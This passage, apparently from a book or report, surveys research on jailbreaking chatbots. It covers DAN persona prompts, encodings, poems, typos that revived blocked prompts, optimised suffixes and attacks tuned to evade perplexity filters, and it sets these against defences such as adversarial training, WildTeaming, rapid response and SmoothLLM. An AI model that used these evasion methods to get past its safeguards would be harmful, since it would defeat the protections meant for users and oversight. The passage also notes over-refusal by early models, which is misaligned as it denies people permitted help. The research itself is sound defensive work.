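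To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, the researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred its models from answering, 30 for each of 13 kinds of request, and asked every combination five times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question. The table gives some of the results for the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March 2023.

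| Kind of request | Success without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 99.3% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 kinds | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

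The overall average understates the effect of jailbreaks on serious requests. GPT-3.5 already answered most questions about law and lobbying, so jailbreaks made little difference there. They sometimes led to more refusals, because a model playing a character might decline anything that did not suit the part. But for fraud, an average jailbreak raised the success rate from under 1% to 63%.

Jailbreaks succeeded equally often, on average, on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other developers, and the most effective ones succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. Researchers had known since 2013 that adversarial images could transfer between networks. Persona prompts may transfer for the simpler reason that developers train all these models to follow instructions in English.

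Shen and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks kept working by running the same 55 prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, although most of the prompts were public and OpenAI could have read them. On the November version it fell to 10.3%. That version refused even to add one and one when the request came with a jailbreak prompt that no longer worked, which led the researchers to suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against such prompts.

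The safeguard was fragile. When the researchers introduced typing errors into a tenth of the words, the highest success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. This suggests that the new version had learned to recognise familiar jailbreaks without becoming much better at refusing the requests they contained. The same pattern had appeared on a small scale in December 2022, when a longer wording of the test-mode claim still worked after the short one had failed.

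Recognising jailbreaks by their meaning would have been difficult too. Most closely resembled ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, so a filter that blocked the jailbreaks would probably have blocked many ordinary prompts as well. OpenAI's separate moderation tool, which checked the model's answers rather than the prompts, lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate by only about nine percentage points.

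These numbers describe models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. They show that seven months of public jailbreaks had made almost no difference to how often the best-known prompts worked, and that when OpenAI finally blocked those prompts, close copies still got through.

### From users' prompts to an explanation

Researchers soon began to study the jailbreaks that users shared. Liu and colleagues, as summarised by Inie and colleagues, sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, also used prompts shared by users, and attributed their success to two causes of failure in safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

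Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for the conflict between training a model to be helpful and training it to refuse. The DAN prompt openly creates this conflict by asking the model to play a character who never refuses, so whenever the model refuses, it also fails to play the part.

Mismatched generalisation is the gap between what a model learns to understand in pretraining and what its refusal training covers. It explains why the encoded requests that users tried soon after the release succeeded. Competing objectives do not explain those cases well, since encoding a request gives the model no new reason to comply.

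Some jailbreaks seem to use both weaknesses. A request for a poem about a crime gives the model a harmless task to help with, and it also differs in form from the requests the developer trained it to refuse. The two weaknesses are more useful for predicting jailbreaks than for explaining them afterwards, because almost any successful prompt can be made to fit one of them. A developer who sees only a user's poem may add poems to the training data, but one who knows about mismatched generalisation would expect other unusual forms to work and would test those too, including ones that no user has reported.

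Users and onlookers had already expressed parts of this. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed that winter, a community college dropout, said that being helpful might be "antithetical to the goal of being harmless". In an online discussion soon after the release, someone suggested that training had blocked the usual way of asking about hotwiring, and that asking for a poem got around this. *Jailbroken* turned such remarks into a general account and tested it.

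Researchers learned from users' jailbreaks, and some of what they learned led to new attacks. Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design further jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues add that automatic methods for generating jailbreaks often start from prompts that users wrote. A defence built on this later research may therefore depend partly on users' work, even if its developers cite only papers.

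### Whether OpenAI was surprised

Within days of ChatGPT's release, people were arguing over whether the jailbreaks had surprised OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thought they had. He supposed that OpenAI believed it was trying hard, but that nobody on its team was really creative about breaking things, let alone as creative as the whole internet.

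Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, strongly disagreed. He replied that the attacks were not hard to find and that OpenAI's staff very probably knew of some. The company's launch announcement had warned that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". He also thought it made sense to release the model with weak protections, because anyone could find the same information with a search engine and the company was mainly worried about bad publicity and nudging users in bad directions. Neither was a great danger if people had to go out of their way to get a harmful answer. On this view, OpenAI might have released ChatGPT even if it fully expected jailbreaks, so the release is not evidence that they surprised the company.

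Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at OpenAI had made a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. He proposed that companies write down their expectations before a release, in enough detail that a milder outcome would count as a pleasant surprise. Another proposal in the discussion was to publish a cryptographic hash of each strong attack found in testing. The hash, a short code computed from the attack's text, would not reveal the text, but anyone who later saw the text could check that it matched. OpenAI could then have proved what it had found without giving users the attacks.

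ChatGPT's own answers provided another argument that OpenAI had been surprised. ChatGPT often answered that it lacked some ability, then showed that ability when a user rephrased the request, which suggested that the people who trained it had believed the denials. One objection was that ChatGPT also made many false statements about itself that nobody at OpenAI could have intended. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, later gave this objection some support. He told Heaven (2023), in the MIT Technology Review article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that OpenAI had not explicitly put in the phrase with which ChatGPT introduced itself as a language model. The phrase had emerged in training, where human raters ranked it highly.

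In the same interview, from March 2023, OpenAI gave its fullest early account of what it knew. Leike said everybody at the company had tried to break the model before the release, and outside groups had done the same. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the tests had produced some unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that the older GPT-3.5 also produced. The team therefore did not treat ChatGPT as a completely new risk. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the biggest concern had been the model's tendency to make things up.

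Agarwal told Heaven that the company had not completely missed jailbreaks, or found them very surprising, because users had to go to such lengths to make them work. Leike also said that OpenAI had known jailbreaking was possible, but that it was very difficult to anticipate the real safety problems that would arise once a system was in use, so the company put much of its effort into watching what people did and reacting.

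Leike and Agarwal were speaking three months after the event and had an interest in seeming prepared. Even so, Christiano was almost certainly right that OpenAI knew users could get past the refusals. The launch announcement predates the jailbreaks, though its wording is vague enough to cover occasional random errors, and Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks through much the same sort of informal testing. But neither Leike nor Agarwal says where OpenAI's knowledge came from. It may have come from published research, the company's own tests or customers who had used the earlier models, so the interview is not evidence that research prepared OpenAI for jailbreaks.

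OpenAI misjudged how many people would be looking for jailbreaks. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool among employees on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Many staff who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. A weakness that a few hundred testers occasionally run into becomes a different problem when a million people can search for it and copy whatever works.

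OpenAI could have learned from its own tests that a model playing a character might drop its rules, and still have had no way to foresee that DAN would spread. Effectiveness alone would not have identified it, because Shen and colleagues found that 129 jailbreaks from outside the 11 largest clusters succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, only slightly less often than the popular ones. Which prompts spread depended partly on which posts amused people and which forums those posts reached.

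A developer can decide to train against role-play, or to add a separate filter, using general knowledge that was available before the release. But it needs the prompts people actually use to train against them, and OpenAI got many of those from its users, adding the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data. The company later described this as part of its plan. In a post that Metz reported in April 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing its models, and that the company was considering a bounty programme for people who found weak spots.

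## Training models on the jailbreaks that have been found

One of OpenAI's first responses to jailbreaks was to train ChatGPT on them. In this kind of training, the developer takes a prompt that got past the model's refusals, pairs it with the refusal it should have received, and adds the pair to the next round of fine-tuning. OpenAI's staff called this adversarial training, a term researchers already used for a mathematically defined method of protecting image classifiers. Whether OpenAI borrowed more than the term depends on how much of that method still applies when the attacks come from a list of users' prompts.

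### The worst case as a training target

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a small average error on typical inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked for more. They wanted the average error to stay small even if an attacker altered every input in the most damaging way allowed. As before, x is an image, y its correct label, d the attacker's change and e the largest permitted size of that change. Let w be the network's weights and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The aim is to find

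min over w of E[ max over d of L(w, x + d, y) ], with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

In the formula, L(w, x + d, y) is the loss when a network with weights w receives the altered image x + d, whose correct label is still y. "Max over d" is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that makes this loss as large as possible. E averages that maximum loss over all the images and labels the network might encounter. "Min over w" is the developer's problem of choosing the weights that make the average as small as possible. Statisticians had used objectives of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

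If the worst-case loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. Nobody can compute this loss exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had used a single step, which makes each pixel lighter or darker by e, whichever would raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues took several smaller steps, and brought the image back within the limit whenever a step went outside it. To check whether this search was missing much worse changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which supports the approximation but doesn't prove it.

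At each training step, the program alters images to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those images. The adjustment changes which attacks work, so the program searches for attacks again at the next step.

Adversarial training gave the network partial protection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 45.8% of photographs altered by the strongest attack in the study. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, down from 95.2% with ordinary training.

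The results for the weaker, single-step attack are more relevant to jailbreaks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large changes made by this attack, the networks learned to cope with those changes but showed no resistance to the attack that took several steps. The researchers blamed the narrow range of examples that a single step produces. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, warns more generally that adding adversarial examples to the training data offers no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

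### What a list of prompts leaves out

Suppose a developer has collected n jailbreaks. Call the first prompt p₁ and the refusal it should receive r₁, and so on up to pₙ and rₙ. Training on the list means finding

min over w of the average of L(w, pᵢ, rᵢ), for i from 1 to n.

Training on known jailbreaks is ordinary fine-tuning on unusual examples. Without the inner maximum, which searched for the worst attack within the limit e, there is no guarantee, because a small loss shows only that the model refuses the prompts on the list. There is also no equivalent of the limit e. A user can write anything, so the developer can't say which other attacks the training should cover.

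Users still search for attacks, however, and when a new version of the model refuses their old prompts, they look for others. They may search better than a program, since people were still finding jailbreaks that automated methods missed. But Mądry and colleagues' program attacked the current network at every training step, whereas a developer who relies on reports has to release a model, wait for users to break it and then train it again.

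Training a model on known jailbreaks should work well against those prompts and less reliably against variants. Shen and colleagues' tests fit this expectation, since adding typing errors made blocked jailbreaks work again, though OpenAI may have blocked those prompts with a separate filter instead of training. Training on a more varied set of jailbreaks should protect against more variants, and developers can add variety by collecting more prompts from users or having a model write them.

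### What OpenAI trained on

OpenAI put jailbreaks that users had found into both its training and its testing data, according to Heaven's March 2023 article. In the weeks after the launch, staff looked at the worst examples that users had found and discussed how to fix each one. Jan Leike said that some had gone viral on Twitter and that some people had contacted the company quietly. Sandhini Agarwal did not say whether OpenAI kept the training and testing sets separate. If the same prompt is in both, the test shows only that the model has learned to refuse that prompt.

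The article also describes an automated method in which one chatbot wrote text meant to make another break its rules, and OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. This description is in Heaven's words, without figures or technical details. Leike was "very optimistic" that targeted adversarial training could make jailbreaking much harder, but was not sure it would ever eliminate the problem.

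Preamble, an AI safety firm that worked with OpenAI, used a similar method. Its co-founder Leyla Hujer told Tech Monitor in the spring of 2023 that human testers usually tried one trick after another until something worked, then added it to the training data. Her firm found this tedious, so it had one language model attack another until the attacks produced something unexpected.

Users who reported jailbreaks did not always get a quick response. Vaibhav Kumar, a student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, emailed OpenAI about a jailbreak that hid a forbidden request inside a programming task. He told Tech Monitor that he heard nothing until his prompts had become popular on Reddit and Twitter. His method still worked on GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023, though the answers were somewhat less toxic.

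GPT-4 is the best-documented case from this period. OpenAI began preparing it for release in early August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, so the safety work began without ChatGPT's users. They contributed later. In the launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI credits six months of work that used lessons from "our adversarial testing program as well as ChatGPT".

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, says that most of the prompts used to teach the model when to refuse came from people using OpenAI's products, with their consent. OpenAI added prompts from its red teamers, prompts written by models and prompts from other datasets. It also paid workers to try to get around the behaviour it wanted and to rank the model's answers. The card doesn't say how many of the users' prompts were jailbreaks, and the attacks it describes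 most specifically came from people OpenAI had recruited.

More than 50 outside experts also tested GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). Their work led OpenAI to collect more data on requests about dangerous chemicals, a subject on which ordinary users' reports might help little.

Another GPT-4 model graded many of the answers during training. It used a set of written rules to classify each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive one or disallowed content. The model in training earned a reward for refusing harmful requests. It also earned one for answering harmless requests, because an early version of GPT-4 had refused too much. To teach the model to tell the two apart, OpenAI used its models to rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse the permitted versions.

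OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure compares two different models and covers all the safety work, so it does not show how much training on jailbreaks contributed. According to the system card, training on the paid workers' attacks made the model more robust but did not fully solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded about as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, so a model can become much better at refusing direct requests without becoming much harder to jailbreak.

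OpenAI later added an example to the system card in which GPT-4 sometimes accepted a Morse code request for an image that it refused in English. The company thanked Shane Jones, a software engineer, for being the first to identify this publicly. *Jailbroken* had already explained why unusual encodings might get past refusal training, but an outsider found this case.

### Jailbreaks from ordinary conversations

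Developers rarely publish their safety data, so outsiders can't tell how varied it is. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, describes an open alternative. It is based on two public collections of conversations between chatbots and people who had not been asked to attack them.

The researchers took prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer from a lightly trained model. They read around 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as giving the model a character to play. They then used GPT-4 to separate the underlying request in each prompt from the tactics around it, and to name any new tactics. GPT-4 recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, which a program sorted by meaning into 5,688 groups.

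Shen and colleagues' DAN collection, examined the same way, yielded only 510 groups. Much of this difference comes from the DAN sample's smaller size of 666 prompts. Its prompts used slightly more tactics each, 6.57 on average against 6.26. It is more informative to compare the DAN sample with sources of about the same size. A sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's public safety data yielded 66 groups, and 400 attacks by PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its own prompt, yielded 162. GPT-4's labels are imperfect and the sources were selected differently, but the gap is large. Users had produced more varied jailbreaks than either the paid workers or the automated method.

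The researchers then used the tactics to generate new jailbreaks. They gave a language model a harmful request and a random selection of tactics, asked it to combine them, and discarded any result that had lost the original meaning or become harmless. Against GPT-4, these prompts succeeded on 79.9% of test requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR's. A developer who wants varied training data needs several distinct jailbreaks for each request, and the difference was larger when the researchers required these within 30 attempts. The new method scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9% when the results for one to five distinct successes were averaged.

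The resulting dataset has about 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. Some prompts are direct harmful requests, some are jailbreaks built from those requests, and the rest are harmless prompts that resemble either a dangerous question or a jailbreak. To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on 300,000 general examples plus different kinds of safety data. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded against the fine-tuned models, and how often the models wrongly refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

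| Safety data used in training | DAN-type jailbreaks that succeeded | Newly generated jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public data, including DAN prompts | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct requests only, harmful and harmless | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful prompts only, direct and jailbreak | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
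| All four kinds | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The model trained on earlier public data, which included DAN prompts, resisted jailbreaks of that type much better than the model with no safety data. Against the new jailbreaks it did almost no better, as one would expect of a model trained on a short list. The researchers suggest another reason for its weak results. Much of the public data was made for comparing pairs of answers, and even the preferred answer in a pair may not be good enough to imitate.

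With all four kinds of data, only 1.7% of the new jailbreaks succeeded, but the same process had produced both the training and test prompts. The 14.0% success rate for DAN-type jailbreaks is a better guide to how far the protection extends, though some users in the original conversations may have pasted in DAN prompts.

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and it resisted the DAN collection less well than the model trained on everything. It had probably learned to refuse anything written in the style of its training prompts. Adding harmless examples in that style reduced wrongful refusals to 1.6% and had little effect on general ability. The model's score fell slightly on one test of following instructions and rose on another. A developer who trains only on users' successful jailbreaks could easily make the same mistake,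 because those jailbreaks don't include harmless prompts that look similar.

Adding 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but good results on both harmful and harmless prompts required up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples.

### Responding to a single example

Large collections take time to build, and a new jailbreak can spread in the meantime. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how much a developer could learn from the first example of an attack. They assumed that the developer could detect a successful jailbreak only after the answer had gone out.

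Peng and colleagues used six methods of attack. One hid the request in a cipher, and another approached the forbidden subject gradually over several turns. For each method they also prepared a variant that the defence would not see in advance, so a defence that had seen one kind of cipher, for example, had to deal with another. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a separate classifier that screened the user's prompts. The most successful defence was to retrain this classifier and leave the chat model unchanged.

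The defence depended on a step that Peng and colleagues call proliferation. A language model received one successful jailbreak, summarised how it worked, and wrote prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each method of attack, then trained the classifier on the resulting prompts together with harmless prompts from real users.

Given one example of each method, the defence reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over the three targets, and that of the unseen variants by 93.6%. Another defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block, also worked well against attacks of the same kind but much less well against the variants.

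Peng and colleagues also measured how much proliferation contributed. When they trained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, repeated to fill out the dataset, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two sets of tests. With all the generated examples, about 1.3% succeeded, a reduction of roughly 90%. The quality of the model that wrote the examples mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, and the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

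All the defences increased refusals of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues describe the increase as minimal for the retrained classifier, whose threshold they had set to keep refusals at about their original level. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations, WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the result look better. They did not test harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, which caused so many wrongful refusals in the WildTeaming experiment.

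Rapid response works only if the developer notices the attack. Some users keep their jailbreaks off public websites for months, so the developer may have to detect them in its own traffic. Even a fast repair comes after at least one attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer could cause great harm. They also warn that attackers who learn how the system adapts may design attacks around it.

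### Ordinary repairs and borrowed methods

Training a model on reported jailbreaks did not require a theory of adversarial examples. Any company that could fine-tune a model would probably have done it within weeks of the first complaints. Dinan and colleagues published the method first, in 2019, as a cycle of attacking and retraining a classifier, but it is so obvious that OpenAI's use of it is poor evidence that the company learned it from them.

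The case that the defence came from research is stronger when a model writes the attacks. Perez and colleagues published this method in February 2022, a year before Heaven described OpenAI's version. The *GPT-4 System Card* offers slight evidence that OpenAI drew on their work. It says the method of grading answers against written rules is related to work by Glaese and Perez, who both co-wrote the 2022 paper. OpenAI's staff clearly knew of these researchers, but the citation is about grading answers and doesn't show where the company got the idea of setting one chatbot against another.

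Hujer's account suggests a plausible way for a firm to have arrived at the idea without the paper, though Preamble's staff may also have read the research. Staff at her company were tired of writing attacks by hand and had a language model that could do it. Tech Monitor traces the firm's approach to red teaming in cybersecurity, which is older than research on language models. Automated attacks would probably have reached commercial developers within a year or two anyway, because language models are good at writing many versions of a text.

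The link is much clearer for rapid response. Peng and colleagues compare proliferation to the method of the 2022 paper, and Ethan Perez is an author of both papers. They also connect it to data augmentation, the long-established practice of making extra training examples by altering existing ones. Their experiment doesn't prove that any product uses the defence, although Peng and a co-author worked at Anthropic.

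The experiments also suggest that many more attacks would have succeeded if developers had relied on reports alone. When there was one report for each method of attack, training on the reports left about nine times as many successful attacks as training on generated variants. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of generating variants for a company with millions of users, because they will send it variants anyway. It is more realistic for a new attack, when the company may have seen only one example and most needs a quick fix.

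Mądry and colleagues' formula deserves less credit, because its guarantee does not carry over to a list of prompts. Some later defences bring back the inner search by altering a model's internal activations instead of its text. For ordinary training on jailbreaks, the image research was mainly useful as a warning that networks could learn to resist one narrow attack and remain open to a slightly different one. Developers who knew this had reason to test each repair on variants left out of the training.

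The long record of failed image defences also gave Peng and colleagues a reason to plan for repairs. Their introduction cites it and notes that attackers had publicly broken one of the best new defences for language models within hours of its release. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind similarly do not rely on training alone. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they say that a model trained to refuse harmful requests must also resist jailbreaks, but they add monitoring and restrictions on who can use dangerous capabilities.

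## Strings found by automated search, and the defences built against them

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described a kind of jailbreak that users had not found. They used a program to search for optimised suffixes, which are strings, usually unreadable, that make a model comply when added to a request it would normally refuse. One suffix could work with many different requests. The program searched on open models, whose weights anyone can download, but its suffixes also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They exploit the dependence of a model's refusal largely on how its reply begins, a weakness that Qi and colleagues later measured.

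Zou and colleagues' method differs most clearly from the jailbreaks that users wrote in the number of attacks it can produce. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Cade Metz (2023) of the *New York Times* that people could create as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time. The group had shown its methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. The companies could block the particular suffixes, but the researchers knew of no way to block all such attacks. Zou and colleagues also said that users' jailbreaks took a lot of manual effort and that developers could often patch them easily. Neither point fits the best-known cases very well, since DAN took little time to write and popular jailbreaks kept working for months.

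### Whether earlier research had predicted this

A month earlier, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had tried to attack chat models with automated search and had mostly failed. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, they let two existing search methods each change up to 30 tokens of a conversation to make a model produce a toxic phrase. The stronger method, in its more favourable setting, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful text.

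Vicuna may have seemed protected by fine-tuning only because the attacks were too weak to reveal its faults. To check, Carlini and colleagues tested the search methods on problems they knew had solutions. They tried huge numbers of short token sequences on GPT-2 until one produced an unlikely word, then ran each method to see whether it could produce the same word. The stronger method solved 11.1% of these cases and the weaker one 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these methods missed most of the known solutions on an old, undefended model, their failure against a newer one doesn't show that it is safe.

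Carlini and colleagues then attacked chat models that accept pictures, because gradient methods work much better on pictures than on text. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tested. Since the right picture could make these models misbehave, they conjectured that a better search might find text that did the same.

That was a real prediction about text attacks on models trained to refuse, and it came with reasons, although it was only that such an attack "may" be possible. It did not include suffixes found on small open models working on the largest commercial ones. That they did work surprised even the people who discovered it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the group had been attacking an open model from Meta when Zifan Wang decided to try ChatGPT as well.

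Earlier research had come close to forecasting these attacks, with its findings on transfer and Wallace and colleagues' warning about shared strings. But none of it involved a model trained to refuse, so a developer reading it in 2022 would have had reason to suspect the danger without finding a specific forecast of it. Carlini and colleagues made that forecast only in June 2023, after ChatGPT's users had made jailbreaks famous. Their paper begins with those users' jailbreaks, which they found hard to study scientifically because people had made them by hand.

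It is easier to show that the tools came from earlier research. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, trace the July search method to one from 2020, before chat jailbreaks. The researchers came from the same field. Matt Fredrikson, another member of the group, had helped to find weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020. Kolter said in a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), that he had worked on adversarial attacks for a long time and had thought he was "finally out". The university's announcement names four researchers, but the project's website also lists Carlini and Nasr as authors, so two of the people who made the conjecture co-wrote the paper that confirmed it.

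### Filters for improbable text

Since the suffixes looked like gibberish, an obvious defence was to detect gibberish. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and p is the probability that the model gives to each. The prompt's perplexity, PPL, is defined by

log PPL = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

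If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, and at 1 in 5,000 it would be 5,000. The filter rejects a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. A long, fluent request can hide a short string by lowering the prompt's overall perplexity, so a second version of the filter divides the prompt into short windows and rejects the whole prompt if any window is too improbable.

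Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the perplexity filter within weeks of the July paper. They presented their work as a trial of defences from image research, most of which detect an attack, try to clean the input or train the network to resist. The filter was their example of detection. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that it would flag the suffix and not the request itself. On five open models, the window version caught every suffix, and the simple version missed about 1% on one model and none on the others.

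The filters also stopped harmless prompts. Averaged over the five models, the simple version flagged 6.3% of a set of ordinary instructions and the window version 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to turn away about one user in ten, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead of refusing them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that perplexity varied too widely between normal inputs for any single threshold to separate them from attacks. One of the attacks it examined raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 cases.

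An attacker who knows about the filter will look for strings that seem more natural. When Jain and colleagues tried this, strings pushed hard towards fluent text stopped working as jailbreaks. When they balanced fluency against jailbreaking and varied the length of the string, at most 32% got past the window version of the filter. Image defences had usually failed this kind of test, so Jain and colleagues wondered whether filters might be stronger for text. They noted that their result depended on the search methods then available, and better ones followed. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports an attack that got past such a filter and still jailbroke Llama 2, a model with strong refusal training. That filter's threshold was looser than Jain and colleagues' so that nearly all ordinary prompts would pass, which a company would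 also want.

Even a perplexity filter that nobody could evade would miss users' jailbreaks such as DAN, which is written in normal English. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of attack on Vicuna, using optimised suffixes and a persona prompt from the Jailbreak Chat website. With a perplexity filter in place, the suffixes succeeded 3% of the time and the persona prompt 90%.

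Google found the same difference when it tested a filter for Gemini against prompt injections hidden in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity, so a filter would flag many harmless messages that contain them.

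Perplexity filters existed before 2023. *LinkPrompt* (2024), a paper on attacks against text classifiers, bases its filter on ONION, a 2020 filter that removes one word at a time and treats the word as suspicious if the rest of the sentence becomes more probable without it. Research therefore came first with both the attack and this defence. Still, anyone who had seen the suffixes might have thought of a gibberish detector without reading about ONION, so the earlier research deserves little credit for the later filters.

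### SmoothLLM's vote among altered copies

Research deserves more credit for SmoothLLM, whose ancestor, randomised smoothing, protects an image classifier by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the label that the classifier gives most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter published an influential version in 2019. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is more than one half. No change to the picture smaller than

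R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. If s is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is about 0.64. The size of a change here means the straight-line distance between the two pictures, treating each pixel value as a coordinate. The guarantee holds whatever the classifier's design, though in practice the developer has to estimate p from a large sample of noisy copies.

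Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, carried the idea over to chat after noticing that optimised suffixes are fragile. If they randomly changed about a tenth of the characters in a suffix, it usually stopped working. SmoothLLM turns this into a defence in four steps:

1. The system makes several copies of the user's prompt and randomly alters a small percentage of the characters in each. It alters the whole prompt, since it doesn't know where a suffix might be.
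2. The chat model answers every copy.
3. A separate check decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. The system takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers on the winning side.

Let N be the number of copies and a the probability that altering a copy makes it safe. If the copies behave independently, the probability that at least m of them are safe is

the sum of C(N, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to N,

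where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N.

A majority vote strengthens whichever tendency the altered copies already have. Suppose, with probabilities invented for illustration, that alteration disables a fragile suffix with probability 0.7 and a persona prompt with probability only 0.1. The chance that at least six of ten copies are safe is then about 0.85 for the suffix and 0.00015 for the persona prompt. SmoothLLM also counts a tie as safe, which raises these figures to about 0.95 and 0.0016. A single altered copy of the persona prompt would be safe one time in ten, so ten copies and a vote protect the user less than one copy would.

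Persona prompts probably survive alteration, because a language model, like a person, can easily follow a story with a few wrong letters. Shen and colleagues' experiment supports this, since typing errors made blocked jailbreaks work again. Random alteration might therefore undo some of the protection that a model had gained from training on familiar prompts.

SmoothLLM did very well against the July suffixes, which it was designed to stop. Without a defence, they succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and the best kind of alteration, SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1%. Even two copies cut the rate on Vicuna to 13.9%. Robey and colleagues also tested it against PAIR, whose prompts are readable. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The average reduction across four models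 was 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. Some readable jailbreaks are evidently more fragile than the persona prompt in the example.

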